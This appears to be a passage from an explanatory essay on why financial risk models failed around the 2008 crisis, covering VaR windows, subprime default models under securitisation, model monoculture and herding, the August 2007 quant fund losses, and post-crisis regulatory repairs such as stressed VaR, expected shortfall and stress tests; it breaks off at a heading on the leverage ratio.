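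Incentives, as well as myopia, could explain why banks' assumptions were so mild. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA asked a group of banks why their stress tests were so gentle. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe one. In a shock that bad, he said, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. If he was right, a longer run of data would not have helped much. Either myopia or incentives could explain why UBS staff rejected harsher assumptions.

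### What a longer window buys

The FSA recommended using much longer periods of data than the usual twelve months, but thought even ten years would probably not have revealed the scale of the risks. A one-year window has a 2% chance of containing a once-in-50-years day, and a ten-year window has an 18% chance.

The drawback is a slower response. Suppose returns are normal and their volatility suddenly doubles. The table shows how often losses would then exceed a 1% VaR calculated by historical simulation.

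| Trading days since volatility doubled | One-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 250 | 1.0% | 7.9% |

After a year, the bank with the short window has an accurate estimate again, while the bank with ten years of data still has about eight times as many exceedances as it should. A bank needs old data to learn about rare events and recent data to learn about current conditions, so no single window length is enough. It can use different data for each, but it still has to judge which old events remain relevant.

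### Loans that changed because they were for sale

Reliance on models helped cause the change in the subprime mortgage market, whereas the changes described so far had nothing to do with the model.

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes between hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, and soft information, which a lender can discover but cannot prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose her job. Collecting soft information costs money, and a lender that intends to sell the loan has little reason to spend it.

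Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default, each costing the loan's holder $50,000. Interviewing all of them, at $300 each, would identify 15 of those 20. A lender that keeps its loans spends $30,000 on interviews and avoids $750,000 of losses. It makes 85 loans, and 5 of them, about 6%, default. If it sells the loans instead, buyers see only the credit score and pay the same price for every loan. Interviews no longer save the lender anything, so it lends to all 100 applicants and 20% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict about 6%.

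Rajan and colleagues tested this on subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, during which the securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value) explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped taking much else into account when setting rates.

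They then fitted a default model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when securitisation was less common. The inputs were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. When applied to later loans, the model predicted that about 6% of those issued in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The next table shows how many percentage points too low the predictions were for 2005 and 2006, and the results of two attempts to repair the model.

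| Default model | Shortfall, 2005 loans | Shortfall, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted to all loans from earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with actual changes in house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

A model refitted in real time would have done worse than either repair, because both used information that no forecaster had at the time. One used house prices from the two years after each loan. The other used the default record of loans issued in 2004, which was not complete until the end of 2006, so nobody could have used it to screen borrowers in 2005.

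Falling house prices explain a large part of the model's errors on loans issued in 2005 and 2006, but they can't explain the earlier errors. National house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, and the model had already underpredicted defaults on every year's loans from 2001. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used loans issued without full documentation in 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on those issued in 1999, then added the 1999 loans to predict defaults on those issued in 2000. The average error was close to zero.

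The pattern of errors also fits the theory. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, about whom soft information is most useful. From 2003 they were also larger for loans without full documentation than for fully documented loans, although both kinds were concentrated in much the same areas and so faced similar local conditions. The study's main weakness is that it measures securitisation only for the whole market, year by year, so anything else that worsened steadily after 2000 could account for some of the errors. Researchers also cannot observe soft information, by definition.

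### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an instance of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. He argued that statistical relationships in economic data reflect decisions people made under the rules and incentives of the time. When the incentives change, people decide differently and the old relationships may not hold. Borrowers with a credit score of 600 defaulted more often once lenders stopped interviewing applicants, because the score measured the same things as before but the group of borrowers had changed.

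Goodhart's law is narrower than the Lucas critique, which covers any change of incentives, including one that has nothing to do with measurement, such as a new tax. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Investors and rating agencies used reported characteristics to decide what a loan was worth, which gave lenders a reason to produce loans that looked good on those characteristics, even when unreported facts pointed to a worse borrower. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) emphasise this incentive in *The failure of models that predict failure*.

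Rajan and colleagues conclude that no statistical technique can correct this kind of failure, and that a longer history is likely to make it worse, contrary to the usual advice to collect more data. A longer record contains more loans from the years when lenders still screened borrowers, which lowers the predicted default rate.

People could still have foreseen the problem. Donnelly and Embrechts quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who asked in 1992 whether securitisation was growing because of better technology or because of "an unfounded reduction in concern about the importance of screening loan applicants". In the theoretical model of Rajan and colleagues, investors understand the lender's incentives and pay less for the loans. Rating agencies seem not to have adjusted for those incentives. In pools of loans from 2005 and 2006, the cushion protecting the AAA tranches was hardly any bigger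 where the default model's errors were larger.

### Models that failed without securitisation

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) question how much of this was due to securitisation. They used millions of US mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans, and used it to predict defaults on loans from all the other years. A model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for home purchases and by more than 52% for refinancing. A model fitted to 2007 purchase loans overpredicted defaults for all the other years, by as much as 363% for 2015.

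Private securitisation of mortgages almost disappeared after 2008, but models of mortgage default kept failing. Even when given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can fit much more complicated relationships, usually did worse than the standard statistical model.

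Kiefer and Mayock argue that the inputs stand in for later misfortunes. A borrower with a 5% deposit owes more than the home is worth if prices fall by 10%, but not if they rise. Among loans issued in 2007, borrowers with no deposit were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among purchase loans issued in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. Rising prices had made a small deposit much less dangerous, even if lenders and borrowers behaved as before.

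This shows that default models can break down without any loss of screening, but not that screening was unimportant before 2007. Kiefer and Mayock's models erred in both directions as the economy improved or worsened, but the errors that Rajan and colleagues found were all in one direction and began while house prices were still rising. Both causes were probably at work, and their effects added up in 2006 and 2007.

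### Risk, uncertainty and the case for faster models

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. The FSA's doubts about inferring probabilities from past prices rest on this distinction. It argued that the method comes from physics, where a random sample reveals the properties of a fixed population. Economic relationships may not form a fixed population. If they do not, no regulation can guard against every danger, and in extreme cases a government rescue may be the only defence.

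The FSA put this under the heading "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". The mathematicians Donnelly and Embrechts objected that banks had too often relied on unsophisticated mathematics. Their reply fairly describes a bank that ignored changes in volatility, but it is less convincing for mortgages, where the more sophisticated method did no better.

Knight's line between risk and uncertainty is also too sharp for much of what happened. Simple GARCH models were accurate before the crisis, which shows that at least some probabilities in finance are measurable. Anyone who understood lenders' incentives could have predicted that defaults would exceed the model's forecast, and for which borrowers, but not by how much. They would have known more than Knight's "uncertainty" implies, but too little to calculate a VaR.

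The practical reply to the FSA is that a model can adapt to change if it updates quickly enough, an argument Finger made about volatility. One way is to include several regimes and estimate each day which one is in force. Suppose a market's daily standard deviation is 1% in calm periods and 3% in turbulent ones, and that this morning the model gives turbulence a 1% probability. If the market falls 4% today, that probability rises to 80%, because such a fall is about 400 times as likely in the turbulent state as in the calm one. The 1% VaR rises overnight from 2.4% of the portfolio's value to 6.7%.

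This works because prices arrive every day and the model already contains a turbulent state. If the standard deviation instead rises to 6%, a level missing from the model, VaR can't go above 7.0%, and losses will exceed it on about 12% of days. GARCH has no such ceiling, since its variance can keep rising as losses grow. Brownlees, Engle and Kelly found in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm* that the ranking of models in this family does not depend on how far ahead they forecast, so a bank need not choose a different one for each horizon. But these models forecast only the size of price movements, and only for assets whose prices move.

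Fitting models to data from several regimes can also help in predicting mortgage defaults. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting the standard model to loans from varied economic conditions generally made it more stable, though it did little for the random forest. The data have to include conditions like those to come, and a model fitted to an average of good and bad years will tend to predict too many defaults in a boom and too few in a slump.

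Faster updating helps much less when the evidence arrives late. A mortgage can take two years to default, and by then the lender has made two more years of loans on the same terms. A model also can't detect a change in something nobody records, such as whether a loan officer still interviews applicants, until the losses appear. If lenders are responding to the model itself, each new version gives them new characteristics to aim for.

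Rajan and colleagues therefore advise particular caution when incentives have changed and there is not yet enough new data to refit the model. Standard & Poor's did not adjust its default model until November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. By then, an index tied to AAA-rated subprime securities was four months into a fall of about 45%.

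## Model monoculture: when many firms rely on the same model

Model monoculture is the reliance of many actors on the same model, or on models that err in the same cases. An error in one bank's default model loses money for that bank but not necessarily for its competitors, whereas an error in a rating agency's model leads every investor who relies on the rating to make the same mistake at the same time. Critics who have long argued that VaR made banks fail together mix up several kinds of sameness that have different effects.

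### Model, data, positions and reactions

Firms can share a model, input data, positions, or a rule for what to do when measured risk rises. Sharing one of these often leads to sharing another, but firms can also share any one without the others.

The three main rating agencies shared a model, the Gaussian copula, so investors who compared their ratings did not get three independent opinions. Suppose each agency has a 10% chance of badly overrating a security. The chance that all three overrate it is 0.1% if their errors are independent and 10% if every error comes from the shared formula. The real figure was probably in between, because agencies using the same formula could still enter different default rates and correlations, and those inputs mattered as much as the choice of copula.

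Firms with different models can still err together if they share data. The five US banks described earlier used three different methods, but after several quiet years all of their VaRs were too low for the crisis. However, banks that underestimate risk together lose money together only if their positions fall at the same time.

Firms that hold the same assets can lose money together even if they use different models. If ten banks own the same mortgage securities and the price drops, all ten lose money. If the banks can wait rather than sell, the losses go no further.

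A rule that makes every bank sell when its VaR exceeds a limit can add a second round of losses, because one bank's sales lower the price of what the others own and push them towards their own limits. The banks must also hold similar positions for this to happen. If half of them own an asset and the other half have bet against it, higher volatility makes the owners sell and the others buy, and they can trade with each other without moving the price much.

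The most dangerous case is therefore when firms hold similar positions and react in similar ways. Shared models and data make this more likely, because they lead firms to make the same trades and reach their risk limits at about the same time.

### Persaud's herd

Avinash Persaud, then a managing director at the bank State Street, argued in his prize-winning 2000 essay *Sending the herd off the cliff edge* that VaR limits could spread the crises they were meant to help banks survive. Banks were setting limits on "daily earnings at risk" (one-day VaR) and selling assets when they exceeded those limits. They also tended to buy what other banks were buying. Copying is an easy way to use other people's information, and bankers' pay often depends on how they do relative to rivals. Bankers are also more likely to lose their jobs over a mistake if their rivals didn't make it too.

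In Persaud's example, a group of banks have all bought Korean property and British technology shares, two almost unrelated assets. Bad news makes the technology shares volatile, and the banks with the largest holdings hit their VaR limits. They sell both assets, so both prices fall and become more volatile. The correlation between them also rises, simply because the same banks are selling both. VaR increases with volatility and correlation, so banks with smaller holdings hit their limits and sell too.

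His evidence was a count of 78 currency crashes across 72 countries since September 1992, with a crash defined as a 10% fall in the real exchange rate over three months. Three years accounted for 70% of the crashes, compared with about 40% if they had been evenly spread. The crises of the late 1990s moved from Thailand and Indonesia to Korea, Russia and Brazil, countries that traded little with one another but had investors in common.

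That pattern suggests that shared investors spread the crises, but it is not evidence that VaR limits made them sell. They could also have sold because lenders demanded repayment or because they were afraid.

Persaud wrote that if only one or two banks followed VaR limits, the limits would protect those banks and slightly help the system. The harm comes when every bank follows them and all the banks own the same assets.

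### Ten banks, and one bank alone

Suppose ten banks each hold 100 of an asset with a daily volatility of 1%. Each bank's 1% VaR is 2.33, which is also its limit. Bad news then doubles measured volatility to 2%. VaR rises to 4.66, and every bank has to sell half its holding.

Suppose each 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, and each 1% fall caused by this selling adds 0.2 percentage points to measured volatility. The ten banks sell 500 between them, so the price falls 5% and volatility rises to 3%. At that volatility a bank can hold only 33.3, so all ten have to sell again. The table also shows the case where only one bank has a VaR limit and the other nine don't sell.

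| | Daily volatility | A bank with a limit can hold | Total sold | Price fall from selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten banks with limits** | | | | |
| After the news | 2.00% | 50.0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| After one round of sales | 3.00% | 33.3 | 667 | 6.7% |
| After two rounds | 3.33% | 30.0 | 700 | 7.0% |
| In the end | 3.41% | 29.3 | 707 | 7.1% |
| **One bank with a limit** | | | | |
| After the news | 2.00% | 50.0 | 50 | 0.5% |
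| In the end | 2.10% | 47.5 | 52 | 0.5% |

With n banks following the rule, volatility s settles where

s = 2 + 0.2n × (1 − 1/s)

The feedback is negligible when there is only one bank, but with ten banks the selling accounts for about 40% of the final volatility, and each bank ends up with 29 instead of the 50 that the news alone would have required.

The example leaves out the banks' losses, which would force them to sell more. Suppose each bank started with capital of 10 and set its VaR limit in proportion to its capital. In the first round it would lose about 1.25 on the half it sold, at an average price 2.5% lower, and 2.5 on the half it kept, which together come to more than a third of its capital. Its limit would shrink by the same proportion, so at a volatility of 3% it could hold only 21 instead of 33.

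### Actual risk as a fixed point of perceived risk

Endogenous risk is risk that people create or amplify by reacting to their own measurements. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) build a model in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* in which VaR limits are the only source of this risk.

In the model, banks maximize profit while keeping VaR no higher than their capital. They are not averse to risk, so only the limit makes them cautious. Other investors buy more of the asset when its price falls. Banks decide how much to hold based on the volatility they expect, and their trading then affects actual volatility. In equilibrium, expected and actual volatility are equal, so actual risk is a fixed point of the function from perceived to actual risk. The banks in the ten-bank example reached such a point, 3.41%, by selling in rounds, whereas the banks in Danielsson and colleagues' model anticipate it.

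The solution is

σ(V) = σ₀ × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x), where x = α²δ / V

Here V is the banks' total capital, σ₀ is the volatility the asset would have without banks, δ measures the size of the other investors, and α is the number of standard deviations the VaR limit covers. Ei is the exponential integral.

With the values Danielsson and colleagues use for their graphs (σ₀ = 40% a year, α = 5 and δ = 0.5), volatility is about 6% when capital is 25 and 28% when it is 12.5. It peaks at 59% when capital is about 4 and falls back towards 40% as capital approaches zero.

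Well-capitalised banks can absorb other people's sales, so they make the market calmer than the news alone would. The calm lowers measured risk, which lets them hold more assets. After losses they have to sell into a falling market, which makes it more volatile than the news alone would. Volatility is highest when banks are weak but still large enough for their selling to matter. In a version of the model with two unrelated assets, the returns become correlated as capital runs down, as Persaud described for Korean property and British shares.

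A VaR model that treats volatility as independent of firms' own actions therefore tends to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues compare the process to London's Millennium Bridge. One pedestrian shifting balance as the bridge sways barely affects it, but a crowd doing so in step made it swing violently.

The model shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how strong it is in real markets. Danielsson and colleagues roughly calibrated the parameters instead of estimating them from data, and the banks in their model all apply the same rule continuously. Their earlier simulations, in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (2004), also produced lower average prices and higher volatility with a VaR constraint than without one, but evidence on whether this happens in practice has to come from markets.

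### Quantitative hedge funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the world suffered record losses. They used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should have cancelled out. The funds began losing heavily on the Tuesday and Wednesday, even though US shares rose on both days and nothing unusual happened in bonds or currencies. The press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far. Viniar described that week as a run of 25-standard-deviation moves.

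Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. They assumed leverage of eight to one, so the positions on both sides add up to eight times the investors' money.

| Day | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
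|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% | 0.0% |

A fund that kept its leverage constant through all four days would have lost about 7%. One that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost 16%, because it missed half of Friday's recovery. Cutting risk was sensible after losing a quarter of the fund's money in three days, and lenders may have forced some managers to do it. But when many funds cut risk together, they added to the losses they were trying to limit.

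Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold off a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after mortgage losses. This moved prices against other funds with the same positions, which then cut theirs. Friday's rebound is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because we would not expect prices to recover so quickly if the strategy had stopped working.

All four kinds of sameness were probably present. The funds searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform. Many also used risk models from the same few vendors. As a result, the funds held similar positions. They also responded to losses in the same way, by reducing leverage.

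Khandani and Lo also use a thought experiment to show that the quality of the models hardly mattered. In it, several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. The strategy is meaningless, but if one fund has to get out quickly, all the others lose money, and the size of the loss depends on how much it sells and how fast.

Their comparison with August 1998 helps to isolate the effect of crowding. Russia's default that month forced Long-Term Capital Management and other bond-trading funds to sell, but the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. By 2007 far more money was following such strategies, and competition had cut the simulated strategy's average daily return, before costs and leverage, from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund needed leverage of almost eight to one in 2006 to match the return that two to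 one had produced in 1998. More money and more leverage both made a forced sale more damaging, but comparing two months cannot separate their effects.

In a 2011 follow-up, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to look for the start of the selling. They identified a 45-minute burst on the morning of 1 August and another on 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 pm. From 8 August, traders who normally make money by buying from hurried sellers seem to have pulled back, which left fewer buyers when the funds most needed them. Khandani and Lo stress that all their evidence is indirect.

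August 2007 is good evidence that crowded positions and forced selling can produce the loop. It is much weaker evidence about VaR, because any rule that made funds cut their positions after losses, including lenders' demands for collateral, would have had the same effect.

### Did VaR limits make banks sell together?

Persaud's argument was about banks, but the evidence from banks is less favourable to it. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, tested whether large US banks' trading positions were similar enough for VaR limits to make the banks sell the same assets at the same time. Banks keep their positions secret, so he checked whether their trading revenues and VaRs moved together, as they should if the positions were similar. He used quarterly reports from eleven banks, covering trading revenue from 1995 to 2003 and VaR-based capital charges from 1998 to 2003.

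| | Average correlation, all 55 pairs of banks | JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in capital charge | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| Trading revenue, relative to trading assets | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Correlations were also low within each type of trading, averaging 0.07 for bonds and other interest-rate products and 0.15 for shares. In the third quarter of 1998, the period in which critics said VaR limits had worsened the turmoil, the banks' total capital charge rose by only 4.5%, well within its normal range. Jorion concluded that the critics' argument had no empirical support.

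Jorion's results count against the idea that all large banks had the same trades, but his conclusion is too strong. His average gives every pair of banks equal weight, but the effect of a bank's selling depends on its size. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America together held 69% of the group's trading assets, and their revenues were highly correlated. Jorion noted this but did not think it threatened the financial system, because trading was a small part of US commercial banks' risk.

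Quarterly figures can also miss a short episode. The simulated strategy recovered most of its August 2007 loss in one day, so a quarterly report would barely have shown it. Jorion acknowledged that his data could hide the risk of fast trading and that his sample was too short to measure correlations in the tails.

A further problem with using the capital charge as evidence is that banks that sell to stay within their limits keep their VaR from rising. In the ten-bank example, volatility more than triples and the banks sell 70% of their holdings, but each bank's VaR is 2.33 at the end, the same as at the start. A small rise in total VaR in 1998 could therefore mean either that banks took little notice of the turmoil or that they sold heavily. Jorion himself wrote that volatility might have risen and banks might have cut their positions.

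Daily data from the 2007–2008 crisis give a better test. O'Brien and Szerszen could follow four banks both before and after June 2007, and the average correlation between those banks' VaRs rose from 0.19 to 0.71. The VaRs probably rose too gradually to have made the banks all sell in the same few days, although the higher correlation is consistent with herding. The average correlation between the four banks' daily trading results fell from 0.25 to 0.12. Two of the banks had enormous one-day losses that distort this figure, but the correlation between the other two also fell, from 0.27 to 0.19. If common selling had driven the banks' results, those correlations should have risen.

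A slower loop remains possible. It would work through gradual changes in borrowing and lending, which daily trading results would not reveal. O'Brien and Szerszen cite work by Adrian and Shin showing that large institutions' VaRs follow market volatility with a lag. Adrian and Shin argue that this makes banks take more risk in good times and less in bad.

The delay that made banks' VaRs inaccurate may also have kept the banks from selling at the same time. If five of the ten banks in the example used a slow model and did not react at first, volatility would reach 2.62% instead of 3.41%. A GARCH model would have given most of the five US banks a more accurate VaR in the crisis, but if every bank had used one and followed it strictly, they would have reached their limits at much closer to the same time. A model that helps one bank can therefore do harm when all banks adopt it, and a test of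 one bank's forecasts would not detect that harm.

The monoculture argument is well supported in its claim that crowded positions and forced selling can make separate firms lose money together. There is also good evidence that banks underestimated their risk at the same time, which can happen without one firm's sales forcing others to sell. The claim that VaR limits themselves drove banks to sell in 2007 and 2008 has much less support, and it cannot apply to UBS's super-senior tranches, which the bank treated as VaR neutral.

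### CoVaR and what a firm cannot see

Ordinary VaR averages over all conditions in the rest of the financial system, good and bad. Conditional value-at-risk, or CoVaR, is a firm's VaR given that other firms are in distress. (Some writers use "conditional VaR" for expected shortfall, which is a different measure.) At the 10% level, it is the loss x for which

P(the firm loses more than x | other firms are in distress) = 10%

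Haldane used Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR method to estimate, from share prices, how stress at other institutions affects the value-at-risk (VaR) of large UK banks. Allowing for that stress raised the median bank's 10% VaR by around 40% and almost doubled it for some banks. He pointed out that for a firm with assets of more than twenty times its capital, a revision of that size could determine whether it survives.

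A higher CoVaR does not prove that one bank's trouble causes another's. Suppose losses are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and "distress" means that the other banks' loss is exactly equal to their own 10% VaR. The ratio of CoVaR to VaR is then

ρ + √(1 − ρ²)

This ratio is 1.37 when the correlation is 0.5, so ordinary correlation could account for most of the median increase that Haldane found. But the ratio cannot exceed 1.41, so ordinary correlation could not account for a near-doubling. Either those banks' losses were more closely linked in bad times than a normal distribution allows, or Haldane's definition of stress was more severe than the one assumed here.

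A firm can estimate its own CoVaR from public share prices, as Haldane did, but only if the past includes periods of distress like the one to come. It can learn even less from its own trading records. Before the bad news arrives, a bank in the ten-bank example has a VaR of 2.33 whether it alone has a limit or all ten banks do. Its holding, the asset's past volatility and its record of exceedances are the same in both cases. The risk depends on what the other nine banks own and what will make them sell, which the bank cannot learn from its own data.

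Crowding can even make a position look safer. Khandani and Lo note that strategies like the one they simulated buy shares that have fallen and sell those that have risen, which tends to smooth out price movements. This reduces measured volatility, which seems to justify more leverage. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened that August, but by 2011 they thought even the funds directly involved may not have understood the wider events.

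A bank also needs to know about the firms it deals with and the firms they deal with. Haldane argued that understanding the consequences of Lehman's failure would have required a map of the whole financial network. No single bank could have drawn one, and he doubted that even the authorities could. But he thought they should try to supply the missing information.

Persaud had made a similar case in 2000, because regulators can examine many banks' books and notice when they have all crowded into one market. But he warned that publishing what they found could start the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent. He proposed that regulators make the banks set aside extra capital without telling them which market was the reason.

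## What regulators changed and how the repairs have performed

Persaud had proposed charging banks extra for crowding into the same positions, but the main changes after the crisis dealt with each bank separately, and each was based on a different explanation of what went wrong. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR figure, calculated from crisis data. It later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, but the US, the EU and the UK have still not fully put the new rules into force. Supervisors also expanded their own stress tests and limited banks' borrowing with a ratio that uses no risk model.

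### Stressed VaR

Regulators based the July 2009 changes, known as Basel 2.5, on the assumption that banks' data came from periods that were too calm. Under these rules, a bank calculates VaR twice for its current portfolio, once from recent data and once from a period of severe stress, and multiplies the sum by at least three. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues at the Federal Reserve explain in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021) that the stressed period was almost always 2008 until 2020.

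A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million needed about $95 million of capital under the 1996 rules. If its stressed VaR is $25 million, it now needs about $332 million. Goldman Sachs had an average VaR of $158 million and a stressed VaR of $336 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to Global Trading's *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*, so adding stressed VaR roughly tripled its VaR-based capital requirement.

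This works well when the recent data come from a quiet period, but only for positions that have already been through a bad one. It would have done little for UBS in 2006, because the bank's super-senior tranches had never been through a crisis. Capital requirements also still rise when markets become volatile, because recent VaR is still part of the total. Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028* quotes the regulator's view that Basel 2.5 was a necessary short-term fix that left some problems unsolved.

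### Expected shortfall in place of VaR

The Committee published its larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Banks that use their own models will calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall for a period of stress instead of a 99% VaR, because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold.

For most portfolios, the 99% VaR and the 97.5% expected shortfall are close. If returns are normal, they are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations respectively. If the tail is a power law with an index of 3, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than VaR, and with an index of 2 it is 26% higher. The difference is much greater for a position that rarely loses money but can lose a lot. The bond in the earlier example, with a 0.7% chance of losing 100, has a 99% VaR of zero and a 97.5% expected shortfall of 28. Expected shortfall also never penalises a bank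 for diversifying.

Expected shortfall reflects a large loss only if the model gives that loss some probability. If UBS had calculated expected shortfall from five years of AAA bond yields, the result would also have been small.

Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen's forecasts of it were too low on the crisis days when losses exceeded VaR. But their average forecast over the whole crisis was higher than the losses on those days, so the main problem was timing.

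Their results also depended heavily on the method. They applied four versions of GARCH to the same revenue data, and the table shows the highest average estimate for the crisis divided by the lowest.

| Bank | 1% VaR | Expected shortfall beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The methods' estimates differed most for banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses and most needed a reliable figure. Basel's 97.5% level should reduce these differences somewhat, since it draws on about six days a year instead of two or three.

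Six days is still a small sample for checking a forecast. If the tail index is 3, the average of six such losses has a standard error of about 23%, even if the bank knows its threshold exactly. If a shortfall forecast were a fifth too low, the excess losses could easily look like bad luck. Counting exceedances is simpler, because each day gives a yes or a no, so regulators have kept that check. Abboud and colleagues note that banks will still validate their shortfall models by counting VaR exceedances. The main statistical test will therefore ignore the size of the worst losses, which capital will depend on.

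The switch probably makes sense because VaR handles concentrated credit positions badly. But the switch does little about the errors that cost banks most in 2008, which came from the inputs to the calculation.

### Risk factors with too few prices

The reform also lets a bank include a risk factor, such as the yield on a certain type of bond, in its expected shortfall only if it has enough real prices for that factor. The Basel standard requires 100 in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. For any other factor, the bank must calculate a separate capital charge from a stress scenario, with limited credit for diversification. A second test compares the daily profit or loss implied by the risk model with that from the bank's full pricing models. A trading desk that fails this test badly loses permission to use its own model.

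These two tests come close to what Finger proposed in 2009, and they fit the UBS case better than any other repair. They are also among the parts the EU has relaxed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) reduces the number of prices a bank needs and turns the profit-and-loss test into a monitoring tool until the end of 2029. The Commission argues that desks have failed the test for reasons unrelated to bad models. It also says so few banks use internal models that data vendors have had little reason to pool prices, which leaves more risk factors short of data than regulators expected. Both points are plausible, but the Commission is loosening the repair best matched to the largest losses before a crisis has tested it.

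### Supervisors' stress tests

In a supervisory stress test, the authority writes a scenario and estimates whether each bank would still have enough capital after it. Nobody has to state how probable the scenario is, and a bank's staff cannot reject the scenario as unrealistic, as staff at UBS did.

The Federal Reserve published its 2020 scenarios on 6 February, a few weeks before the Covid-19 crash. Abboud and colleagues compare the harshest one with what happened.

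| | Fed scenario | Actual move, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US shares (S&P 500) | −26% | −34% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
| Oil price | −32% | −67% |
| Extra yield on five-year AAA municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade corporate debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial mortgage securities | −44% | −12% |

The actual figures are measured from the highest to the lowest value in the quarter, which makes them look somewhat larger, but the pattern is still informative. The scenario was far too harsh on corporate credit and mortgage securities, which had collapsed in 2008, and far too mild on municipal bonds. This fits Taleb's earlier warning that people prepare for the last crisis. However, the scenario was not a forecast, and a bank with enough capital for a repeat of 2008 could absorb a different shock of similar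 size.

A more serious objection is that the supervisor's test puts one model at the centre of every bank's planning, which gives banks a reason to hold assets for which the test projects small losses. A five-year bond loses roughly 4.5% of its value for each percentage point that its yield rises. At that rate, the wider spread in the scenario implied a loss of about $13 million on $1 billion of municipal bonds, while the actual widening implied about $97 million, before counting the fall in Treasury yields. There is no evidence here that banks bought these bonds to improve their test results, but if many had, they would all have underestimated their losses at the same time.

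Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, raised this danger in a 2013 speech as a reason for not publishing the Fed's models in full. He argued that if banks could copy the models, they might stop building their own, and all would share the same blind spots. But secrecy makes the models harder to criticise, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them and invite comments. The Fed also changes its scenarios every year, which makes it harder for banks to tailor their portfolios to them. The European Central Bank's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) put complex trading portfolios through multiple market scenarios. That seems the better approach, because a portfolio tailored to one scenario will tend to do badly in another, though all the scenarios still come from the same institution.

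### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Britain's FSA made these tests compulsory after the crisis. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $50 billion of super-senior tranches. A 20% fall in the tranches' value would wipe out the capital, so the staff have to ask what could cause such a fall. Because the size of the loss is fixed in advance, they cannot choose a comfortably small one.

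AIG's staff could have assumed the company had run out of cash and worked backwards to the causes, without needing a copula or a default probability. This would have led them to the collateral clauses in the default protection AIG had sold, the effect of a rating cut on those clauses, and the cash AIG owed to borrowers of its securities.

These tests are weakest at the last step, when somebody has to decide whether the scenario is likely enough to act on. A manager who thinks a 20% fall in AAA securities is absurd will file the report and change nothing. Banks keep the results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests have changed a decision.

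### The leverage ratio

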